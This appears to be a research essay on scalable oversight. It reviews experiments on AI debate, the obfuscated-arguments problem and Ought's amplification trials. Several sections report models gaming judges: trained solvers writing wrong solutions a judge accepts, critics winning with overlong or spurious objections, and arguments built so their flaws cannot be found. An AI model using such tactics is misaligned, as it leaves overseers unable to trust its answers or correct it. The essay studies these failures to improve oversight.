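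Otherwise the question is empirical. Pfau suggested testing debate on whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could describe a different but correct proof, so checking its steps would not settle the matter. The honest debater would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural or clear, which is close to the judgement involved in good research advice. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in such a case. If debaters regularly found some, that would support the protocol much more strongly than success on questions with obvious supporting facts.

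A useful study would start with questions whose answers the researchers know, and have debaters build the most stable honest arguments they can. The researchers could then calculate each argument's sensitivity, count its levels, and report how many arguments would be practical to judge. The questions would need to include cases that critics consider hard, such as translation, as well as those where evidence is easy to collect. The researchers could test for independence by planting the same mistake in several sources and checking whether judges noticed that the sources shared it.

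Barnes wants to know whether well-trained judges reach the right answer very reliably, a stricter standard than whether debate beats some other method by a measurable margin. Her old physics puzzles would be a natural place to start testing this. Each has a known answer, and the honest debaters of 2020 may never have looked for a second, independent way to show it.

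## Debate: whether later experiments could have detected the problem

Many researchers tested debate after 2020, and several found that it helps judges. Their results are evidence about obfuscated arguments only if such an argument could have come up in the test and the researchers could have recognised it. For one to come up, the questions have to allow an argument so long or difficult that the honest debater cannot find the flaw, and the other debater has to argue well for a wrong answer. To recognise one, the researchers need to know why a judge was wrong, since a judge can also side with a dishonest debater through inattention.

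### Debates about a hidden story

The early studies mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. In 2022 Parrish and others had people write arguments for the competing answers, with pointers to key quotations, and showed these arguments to judges who had too little time to read the passage. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), these short debates did not make the judges more accurate.

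Later studies hid the passage from the judge, except for the quotations that debaters chose to reveal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and others compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. Judges did better with debate when the debaters were skilled people, but GPT-4 did not debate well enough to produce the same benefit. Khan and others used stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and that people made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model on debates against itself and found that this also made the judge more accurate.

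When a passage is hidden from the judge, the debaters can still read it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a character left home out of anger, when she left to find work. The honest debater can find a sentence about the job by reading the story once, at most a few thousand words, and end the dispute by quoting it. In Barnes's puzzle about the two pipes, the honest debater could see the whole argument and still had nothing to quote. Success with hidden passages is therefore good evidence that debate can bring out facts that the debaters know and the judge doesn't, but hardly any evidence about errors that the debaters cannot find themselves.

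Michael and his co-authors came close to describing the problem when they listed their study's limits. They warned that on some questions, both debaters' best strategies might produce arguments too complex for the judge to understand, ending in stalemate. In an obfuscated argument, however, the debaters can't locate the flaw either.

Zachary Kenton led a 2024 study that included tasks on which the debaters' only advantage over the judge was being more capable. Carro and colleagues report that, without a passage hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An honest debater could conceivably have lost one of these debates to a wrong argument with no visible flaw. But a low score for the judge would not distinguish that from the judge misunderstanding a good rebuttal.

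Researchers at New York University planned a harder test, in which people who had never programmed would judge debates about what a piece of code does. They ran two pilots and dropped the project in that form, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. A study of obfuscated arguments needs a model that can argue convincingly for a wrong answer, but companies train their models not to lie.

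### Weak judges on code, logic and expert questions

In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako reported that the debaters' arguments often did not help judges. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the proposed answers were at least as accurate as judges who also read the arguments. On one set of programming tasks they were significantly more accurate, because the debaters had persuaded the other judges to accept wrong programs.

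In their next experiment, described in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave the second debater more freedom. One copy of a strong model solved a problem, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. For comparison, the judge also saw the first model defend its solution without a critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised that score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no real difference for the other two.

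In one example where the critic helped, a program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have subtrees whose sizes added up to s, and it rejected s only when s was smaller than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so with three nodes a sum of three is impossible. The judge checked this and changed its verdict. In another case, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection, citing a special case that wasn't in the code.

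Elasky and colleagues do not discuss obfuscated arguments, and their tasks make such arguments unlikely because a single failing input refutes a program of any length, although the critic may not find that input. The researchers separately measured how well the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and found that debate helped only when the critic was better at this than the judge. A test for obfuscation would also need to measure whether a critic who knows that a solution is wrong can locate the error.

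Rebuttals after the critic's first message also made little difference, since judges who read them reached the same verdict as judges who didn't in 94% to 99% of cases. Obfuscation is a danger when debaters divide a claim into smaller and smaller claims over many rounds, which these debaters never did. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* complained that the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

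They ran into another difficulty with mathematics. Models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published only months earlier. A critic could therefore show that a step was wrong without showing that the answer was wrong. Anyone studying hidden errors in mathematics will need to know which steps are wrong as well as which answers.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used questions on which a flaw would be harder to find. They took graduate-level and expert questions from three benchmarks and kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In a standard debate, each model defended its answer for five turns before a much weaker judge. In the researchers' proposed alternative, the two models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either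 could adopt the other's answer.

| What the final answer rested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Both models' separate arguments, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger model of the pair | 64.6% |

One of the two models was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that on average, and on the hardest benchmark judges chose correctly only 33% to 44% of the time. Judges also contributed little to the collaborative method, because the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. The method's score of 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the model that was wrong conceded. Always believing the stronger model would have scored higher, though a judge would not necessarily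 know which model was stronger.

Jiang and colleagues mention prover-estimator debate only in passing, as an attempt to protect honest debaters. They assume that both models are trying to reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would threaten their method about as much as it threatens debate. Even so, theirs is one of the few recent designs in which something like an obfuscated argument could easily have occurred, because a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer in quantum chemistry can give a long justification whose mistake its opponent never finds. The scores on the hardest benchmark are consistent with this happening often, but also with weak judges preferring the more confident speaker. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to check whether the correct model ever named the faulty step in the debates it lost.

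Carro and colleagues returned to human judges, recruiting 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

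Carro and colleagues mention obfuscated arguments once, when they describe earlier theory. Their debates had no room for one, because each debater had three turns of at most 100 words and the disputes were about facts, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, also studied debate without a fixed procedure for dividing up claims. OpenAI's team had a lot of trouble with this form of debate in 2019.

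### Training debaters to win

A model that is only prompted to debate has never been rewarded for fooling a judge. Training supplies that reward, so an experiment that trains debaters is more likely to produce obfuscated arguments. The 2018 proposal was also about training debaters.

Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a way to imitate training without changing a model's weights. For each question, the team sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination. The team could then calculate what would happen if, for example, the first debater always submitted the most convincing of ten solutions and the critic always submitted the most damaging of ten critiques. Each question took more than 50,000 calls to the debating model and cost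 about $500.

The 28 main questions covered programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best reduced accuracy by exploiting the judge's errors. Adding a critic prevented this, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further, but rebuttals made results worse on the formal proofs. Choosing better critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. If that result held up, it would be a problem for debate, which depends on the opponent getting better as the liar does. The team thinks the questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the first debater too light, for a stronger critic to matter.

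Arcadia's write-up does not discuss obfuscated arguments, but it describes a similar problem among its limitations. To save money, the team turned off the debaters' private reasoning. A critic that started writing before it had found the flaw would often claim several false flaws and withdraw them before finding the real one, and by then the judge no longer trusted it. This critic failed because it had no time to think, whereas more thinking did not help in Barnes's examples. An experiment that varied the critic's thinking time could distinguish the two problems.

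Google DeepMind did train a model, and on a much larger scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solve competition mathematics problems and also play the critic, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. For comparison, they also trained a model on the judge's verdicts without a critic. That model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, against 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

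The critic could cheat too. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think training will usually go this way unless something restrains the players, and they limited critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle point. Wells and others, who trained smaller models in a similar way that year, found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

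Kenton and colleagues describe their study as being about reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of a judge's errors, and do not mention obfuscated arguments when they set out the problem and the main result. Yet their design could have revealed some, because the model had a strong incentive to write convincing wrong solutions and the researchers had the true answers. If the model had learned to write solutions whose flaws the critic could not expose, the judge's verdicts should have become less reliable, and for a long time they didn't. This is only mildly encouraging, because the critic can often solve a competition problem itself, get a different answer and look for where the two solutions diverge. The judge also reads the whole solution, so it doesn't rely on the debaters to choose the right branch, as it would if the argument were too large to read.

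### The test of the prover and the estimator

Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* is the only one of these experiments built around a protocol meant to stop obfuscation. They trained one model as Alice, the prover, and another as Bob, the estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, and both debaters could read the passage each question was about. Larger models from OpenAI and Google judged the final claims. Most runs used a model with one billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

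Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly all of them a probability of about one half. An eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds and did no better.

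Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not carry over to models trained in the usual way, and they call the failure structural. But their own measurements suggest that Alice hardly learned any strategy. Their abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, yet a standard measure of how far Alice had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. In the main runs she received an update only once every five rounds, for at most 100 rounds, or about 20 updates. Guan and Hou list model size among the likely reasons for the lack of learning.

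Guan and Hou also trained Bob differently from the theory. In the theory, he loses points when Alice exposes a contradiction between his estimates, but they trained him to minimise the squared error of each estimate separately. When one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, this training teaches him to give each claim a 90% probability, but it doesn't teach him to link the estimates so that they rule out all ten being true.

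Guan and Hou's experiment was even further from testing obfuscation. They kept the debates shallow to save computing power, built no examples with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. They report that their system failed to learn even when nobody was trying to deceive. The result is a useful warning that the protocol may be hard to train, and they propose sensible next steps, such as first training Bob alone until his estimates are good. But the experiment doesn't show whether a trained Bob would stop a liar from benefiting.

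Their account of earlier work is unreliable in places. They write that the 2018 paper proved its theorem for debaters who run in polynomial time, but the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. They also write that the judge in the original protocol chooses which smaller claims to examine, when the opposing debater does. They say the study by Michael and others tested long-form question answering with unreliable models, though its main result came from people debating multiple-choice questions about hidden stories. They cite a 2021 workshop paper by Khan and others on questions that require several steps of reasoning, where other researchers cite the 2024 study of persuasive debaters.

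### How reliable a judge has to be

In 2025, while discussing prover-estimator debate with Barnes, Irving said that the studies that followed OpenAI's trials had been too weak to detect the problem. The designs described here support his judgement for studies that used hidden passages or short factual disputes, but the newer experiments with training had not yet appeared when he said this. If he is right, the lack of reported obfuscated arguments since 2020 offers little reassurance.

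None of these studies meets Barnes's demand for well-trained, very reliable judges. The OpenAI team had aimed for judges who were right more than 90% of the time, but Carro and colleagues' human judges, who had no training and read a single debate, reached 65% at best. Most of the studies test whether debate beats consultancy, which it can do even if the judge is wrong 40% of the time. Fair comparisons help someone choose between methods, but a model in training will repeat whatever wins, so even a small class of arguments that reliably fools the judge can come to dominate its behaviour. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) instead object, in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, that the experiments on debate do not carry over to other forms of oversight.

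Anthropic (2023) described a design closer to what Barnes wanted. The judge would train extensively with the same debaters on questions with known answers, so that everyone could learn which habits of argument led to accurate verdicts. The judge would also consider the whole argument instead of one disputed step. Anthropic expected this to make debates more robust, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to resolve and others perhaps impossible. Questions that depend on long, fragile arguments would presumably be among them.

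### Debate research in late 2026

Research on debate continues. Google DeepMind is the most visible group: Kenton's training experiments appeared in August, and one of its researchers co-authored the theoretical protocol that Li and colleagues published in October. Li and colleagues still describe obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for earlier theory. The UK AI Security Institute announced in 2025, with *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, that debate would be one of its new alignment team's research agendas. Carro's group, centred on the University of Buenos Aires, published in October. In November *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argued that research on scalable oversight should concentrate on what models can learn, which is where Guan and Hou's attempt failed.

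Smaller organisations are planning tests that would address the disputed point more directly. Arcadia wants to study protocols that reward debaters for repeatedly splitting a problem into simpler claims. Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, want to move on to long records of an AI agent's work and to research proposals, where a hidden assumption can spoil an otherwise sensible plan.

### An experiment that could settle it

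Before a study could settle the question, the researchers would have to show that their measurements can detect an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano's factoring example provides an easy test. If the researchers choose two large primes, multiply them and keep the primes secret, they know which of the dishonest debater's claims about the factors is false, while both debaters can only guess. If the measurements do not pick out this debate as unusual, they would probably miss a subtler one.

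The main questions should have known answers that take long arguments to establish, such as theorems whose proofs run to hundreds of steps. Ideally, a computer could check each step. The labels need care, because even ordinary benchmarks contain many mistakes. For the June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers had to drop several datasets because the supplied answers were too often wrong. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides reasoning with the errors already marked, which would be useful for training judges and testing critics. The study would also need a debater trained over many rounds to win while defending false conclusions, because an error planted by a researcher may be much easier to find than one in an argument selected for being convincing.

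For each false argument, the researchers would record how confident the honest debater is that the conclusion is wrong, which step it picks as false, and what the judge decides. Suppose honest debaters rejected the conclusions of 100-step arguments 95% of the time but picked the false step only 2% of the time, when random guessing would find it 1% of the time. That would be clear evidence of obfuscation, whatever the judge decided. If they instead found the step 90% of the time and the judge still sided with the dishonest debater, the problem would be the judge's decisions, which better training or clearer rules might improve.

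The same judges would also have to assess honest arguments of equal length while an opponent insists there is a mistake somewhere in them. Otherwise a judge could score well by distrusting every long argument, which is the loss of completeness that Barnes complained about. The researchers could run prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol on the same questions and count how many true conclusions each one rejects.

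Researchers should then lengthen the arguments and give the honest debater more time to think. If an argument ten times as long needs only about ten times as much thinking, and the debater still finds the flaw, developers can plan for the extra thinking that obfuscation requires, at least in that subject. If the debater's success rate falls towards chance however long it thinks, the 2020 objection holds for trained AI systems as well as for people debating physics puzzles.

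Barnes's standard also determines how many debates the study needs. To be 95% confident that trained judges are wrong less than 1% of the time, researchers would need about 300 debates with no wrong verdicts. With Arcadia's method, 300 short debates would cost about $150,000, and longer ones would cost more because the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Training the debaters, as Google DeepMind did, avoids sampling every possible continuation, but only a group that can afford to train a capable model to deceive could do this.

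## Amplification: whether argument or experiment changed the work

Amplification works only if people can split hard questions into easier ones, which researchers can test without AI by having people do the splitting. Ought spent about two years on such tests. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky argued that even a successful split might not produce a safe system. By the end of 2021, Ought was building a research assistant, and Christiano was working on eliciting latent knowledge.

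### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the assistant X and the person H, and write Amplify^H(X) for the team that H forms with several copies of X. Asking a person to split every question would take too long, so they also train a model, H′, to imitate how H does it. Four processes run side by side:

1. H receives a question and asks a smaller one, which X answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H answers the original question, and the system stores the whole record.
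2. H′ learns from the stored records to predict what H asks and how H answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and works through many more questions with X, producing pairs of questions and answers.
4. X learns from these pairs to give the team's answer in one step.

One toy task uses a rule, σ, that moves each of 64 items to a new place. To find where an item ends up after 50 applications, H asks X where it is after 25, then asks where the item in that place would be after another 25. H can look up the result of a single application, so H can work out two or three applications without X. Once X has learned those answers, H and X together can manage four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. X is always slightly less accurate than the team it imitates, and the team needs several correct answers from X for each harder question, so errors can build up.

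They stayed small enough for X to learn all five tasks, though training took about twice as much computation per question as training on correct answers. H was a program in these experiments, so they didn't show whether people could do H's job.

Christiano and colleagues expected that a person could coordinate several copies of an AI system, X, to do better than one copy. For example, a person comparing two designs for a transit system could ask separate copies about costs, risks and which passengers each design would serve badly. They expected this to work because the improvement can be small, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better, and because the copies don't compete for promotion as members of a human organisation might.

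The finished X need not solve problems the way the team did. It may use rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole, which Christiano and colleagues welcomed because solving the pieces separately is often inefficient. But someone who could follow every step of the team's work might then be unable to follow X's.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky wrote down his objections in March 2018, seven months before the paper appeared, and later published them with Christiano's replies. His main objection was that a system built of aligned parts need not be aligned. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules that let the room he sits in hold a conversation in Chinese. If the room can understand Chinese when the man doesn't, the man also can't make it order the food he likes.

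Yudkowsky's main example was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. If each copy in the team worked for one day, started out knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening, he did not see how the copies could invent the method except by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program. They might all be good people, but none would understand the optimisation, so none could tell whether the system was using it for good or evil.

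Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation. He hoped to start with weak agents that did none of this optimisation, combine them in ways that added none, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation together, in which case the method would fail. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can split up thinking in this way. He wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then run the experiment.

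Yudkowsky also pointed out that amplification has no signal from outside the team to show whether it is improving. If a Go program stops getting better when given more computing time, training a second program to imitate its long deliberations will not produce a champion. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers that way, even if each had only a short time.

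Yudkowsky was more enthusiastic about imitation. If people reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can check that the program works, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden purpose. But he thought an AI able to imitate someone perfectly would have to be far more capable than that person, so its builders would already need to know how to align a dangerous system. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped that smarter overseers could detect hidden purposes by examining the AI's thinking, and said he would consider his approach largely doomed if someone showed that this was impossible.

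Christiano called these legitimate difficulties and agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of them, but he thought other approaches faced them too. Yudkowsky doubted that the method could work unless one already had an aligned superintelligence, yet he urged donors to give Christiano as much money as he could use. The exchange led to concessions but did not change the research. The paper that followed in October discusses whether people can split up tasks, but not whether the resulting team would share its members' aims.

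### Ought's experiments with people

Between September and November 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay on Project Euler problems, which require both mathematics and code. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper. Each programmer had ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier programmers' notes, add something useful and hand over. Ought (2018) reported that they solved four of 40 problems in 281 attempts, which took about 47 hours in total.

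The relay teams' result is less bad than it sounds. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem, and the teams spent an average of about 70 minutes on each. The result doesn't show how much slower the relay was, or whether more time would have helped. Some of the players could not have solved the problems alone either.

On one problem, 41 players in a row failed to fix a bug in a single line of code, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the bug. One participant remembered ten pages of notes that took a whole turn to read, but made good progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

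Unlike the relay, a second set of trials, closer to amplification, required players to split problems into separate questions. Over seven one-hour sessions, small groups from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person usually had 90 seconds to answer a piece of the question or split it further. Questions that took one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. Ought concluded that splitting up thought seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the trials probably hadn't reached the hardest part.

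In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split up the work of producing answers to having them split up the work of judging answers. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, and a preference between two answers can serve directly as a reward for training an AI. But Ought had also learned from its trials that answering any interesting question took an enormous tree of smaller questions.

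In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was lying. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a new judge chose between the experts' answers to each one in the same way. More than 60 people were soon working a combined total of more than 150 hours a week, but these trees of questions also grew large. In one, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which is close to debate. In October 2019 it reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

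Ought (2020) used much smaller trees in its last published experiment. One person read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with quotations and smaller claims. A second person added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw only one step, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, whose arguments had one to five steps.

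Judges often disagreed about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their judgements. Ought called the method "brittle". The two-level arguments led to the right verdict on 69% of the claims with the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the results, and on 55% with another plausible choice. Guessing would give about 50%.

Some of the mistakes came from the rules. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world, when the reviewer was glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The supporting evidence did not include the reason for the reviewer's pleasure, but the second reader could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that something is missing. Other mistakes are harder to blame on the rules. In one review, a paragraph made the film sound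 good although no single sentence said so, and a judge who sees only short quotations can easily miss that.

Ought expected deeper trees with simpler steps to help, but deeper trees would also need more reliable judges. If judges correctly accept 90% of valid steps, and their errors are independent, a true claim passes 59% of the time with five steps and 12% with 20.

### Why Ought stopped

Ought later wrote that it had finished these experiments at the end of 2019, but its January 2020 report set out follow-up work, including trees five levels deep and claims about whole collections of books. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, shared the report on the forum LessWrong. The researcher Wei Dai later asked what had happened to the promised experiments and what that implied for this kind of alignment method, but received no answer there.

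Ought still had funding in 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a grant of $1,593,333 and still describes the organisation as doing research on factored cognition.

The fullest explanation from the time is Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), which introduced Elicit, originally a forecasting tool. It says human work is too expensive to provide good reasoning on the scale Ought wanted. It lists factored cognition among several "yet unproven" approaches that might help machines exceed human performance, and calls forecasting a proving ground for delegating thought to AI. It does not mention the relay or the film reviews.

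Language models had also improved. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to break estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, into steps. The model's steps matched people's only 15% of the time. Byun and Stuhlmüller, two of Ought's leaders, begin their account of Elicit with the June 2020 release of GPT-3, which could do many tasks without special training.

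Ought maintained that Elicit continued the earlier research, with language models in place of people. By 2022 researchers were using Elicit to review scientific papers. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, Elicit could use a model to check each paragraph for mention of a placebo, then combine the answers. Ought argued that supervising such steps was safer than rewarding an AI for its final results, because an AI can learn to game the measure used to judge them. In a public Q&A that August, Ought also said that its staff liked building things and that a product gave them faster feedback.

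The claim of continuity fairly describes Elicit's design. But people can check whether a study was double-blind by reading it, so success with Elicit is weak evidence of success on questions that no one can judge.

### Wentworth's attack and the replies

In a 2022 post that he described as an uncharitable rant, John Wentworth criticised the whole idea of splitting problems up. He called HCH, the idealised limit of amplification, an infinite bureaucracy, and argued that bureaucracies work badly because coordination is difficult, even though most bureaucrats honestly try to help. In his example, a business owner who knows nothing about law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law. He added that companies haven't solved such problems despite having had every reason to for centuries.

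He also cited Ought's relay. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that someone would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. His account leaves out the cases Ought published in which players built quickly on each other's work.

Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was too confident. He argued that economic theories mostly attribute the failings of firms and markets to conflicts of interest, and that copies of one person would have far fewer of these. Wentworth answered that people also need prices and credit to tell each other what things cost. At start-ups where he had worked, about 20 people who mostly shared a goal still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also feared that a persuasive but wrong message could start deep in the tree and travel upwards because each person found it urgent enough to pass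 on. In a large enough tree, the messages that reached the top would be the most persuasive of a vast number.

Shah argued instead that a human organisation has to teach its working methods to every new employee, while a team of identical AIs has to learn them only once, so it can use much more elaborate ones. Wentworth accepted this point, and said that if the method depended on it, testing it with people should be a high priority. Shah also noted that if every agent can ask two questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2^100 agents, far larger than any that has existed. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

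Shah had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. He thought ten-minute turns would be nearly hopeless for one of the harder problems and would make the work more than 50 times slower, so that it would need over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, and half-hour turns would have made him more hopeful. Since he and Wentworth both expected the relay to go badly, its failure gave neither much reason to change his mind about amplification. A useful trial would have needed a task on which they disagreed, a point Christiano had made to Yudkowsky in 2018.

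Jungwon Byun of Ought, posting as jungofthewon, made a similar complaint. She thought people could go on forever trading real-world examples for and against splitting problems into parts. She asked how alignment researchers could learn more from results, perhaps by registering their predictions in advance.

### The limits Christiano accepted

Wentworth thought that experiments had corrected Christiano's course. He recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do when Ought's trials failed, and Christiano answering that he would return to more foundational research. Three years later, Christiano had done so.

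Christiano explained the change differently in 2021, when a reader asked whether anyone was still pursuing amplification. He answered that it remained a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but that it was still a research direction and every version so far was unsatisfactory in some way. He described two limits and did not mention Ought.

One limit is that a model may have learned things that no series of smaller questions would bring out, like the translator's knowledge of two languages described earlier. The other is the size of the tree of questions. Christiano had hoped that a model could learn the conclusion of an enormous tree without anyone writing out the tree. After the work on obfuscated arguments, he thought the tree could still be far larger than a person could read, but no larger than the model's abilities allowed. He had discussed some of these problems before 2018 without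 knowing whether they would require a different algorithm or only small adjustments.

His proposed successor was imitative generalisation. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing in snow. A network trained on them may learn to recognise snow, and then get a husky on grass wrong. In imitative generalisation, the AI instead searches for notes, z, that would help a person label the photographs. It looks for the notes with the highest value of

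log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the labels, and the sum measures how well a person using the notes would predict each label yᵢ from its photograph xᵢ. "Huskies look like wolves" and "huskies are dogs in snow" fit these photographs about equally well, but people find the second much less plausible. A person then uses the highest-scoring notes to label new photographs, and a second model learns to imitate those labels.

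For translation, the notes could be a dictionary and a grammar, which would let someone who speaks only one of the languages use what a model had learned about the other. But useful notes might be far too long for anyone to read, and people would then need amplification or debate to consult them. Christiano said the new method had much the same limits as HCH. He also acknowledged that it didn't handle every case, and was turning to the hardest ones. That work led to the contest on eliciting latent knowledge.

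### What survived

OpenAI kept the idea of splitting tasks but dropped much of the original loop. In 2021 Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and others trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise sections of a novel, then summarise the summaries until only one was left. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched human ones in quality for about 5% of the books, but many of them read like lists of events. The researchers had fixed in advance how to divide the books, so people did not have to work out how to split up an unfamiliar problem well.

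The following year OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people using the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The lead researcher, William Saunders, had worked on Ought's experiments. Wu had helped Ought train GPT-2, and Ouyang had commented on Ought's trials, so some of Ought's experience probably reached OpenAI. Saunders and his colleagues also found signs that models can detect flaws they do not put into words, a version of the limit Christiano had accepted.

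Later tests with language models confirmed that splitting problems into steps helps and that errors build up. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17% and 1.6%.

In 2025 researchers at Cognizant's AI laboratory overcame this problem for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes more than a million moves. They gave each copy of a language model a single move to work out, had several copies vote on each move, and completed the puzzle without a mistake. The copies received the strategy in advance, and each move had one right answer. Voting would help less with the film reviews, where many judges overlooked the same missing evidence.

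The repaired debate protocols of 2025 and 2026 also still use splitting. But Christiano and colleagues left the full experiment to future work, and no one seems to have published one in which people repeatedly amplify an AI on real tasks too hard for anyone to judge.

### Which causes the evidence supports

Argument is the most likely reason Christiano's work changed. He named two limits that led him to imitative generalisation, both of them conceptual. Experiment also contributed, because he and Barnes took the problem of hidden errors more seriously after OpenAI's debate trials. Christiano therefore narrowed amplification and then set it aside in favour of a successor. Yudkowsky's objection about aligned parts received a reply, but nobody tested the objection, and there is no sign that it caused the change.

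At Ought, experiments clearly changed the methods. The size of the trees contributed to the move from producing answers to judging them, and the judges' disagreements led Ought to plan better rules and deeper trees. Its decision to stop using people is harder to explain. Ought's statements support explanations based on the cost of human work, better language models and the appeal of a product. Ought did not say that the experiments had failed or that a critic had persuaded anyone. Wentworth's attack came more than two years after the decision, so it could not have been a cause.

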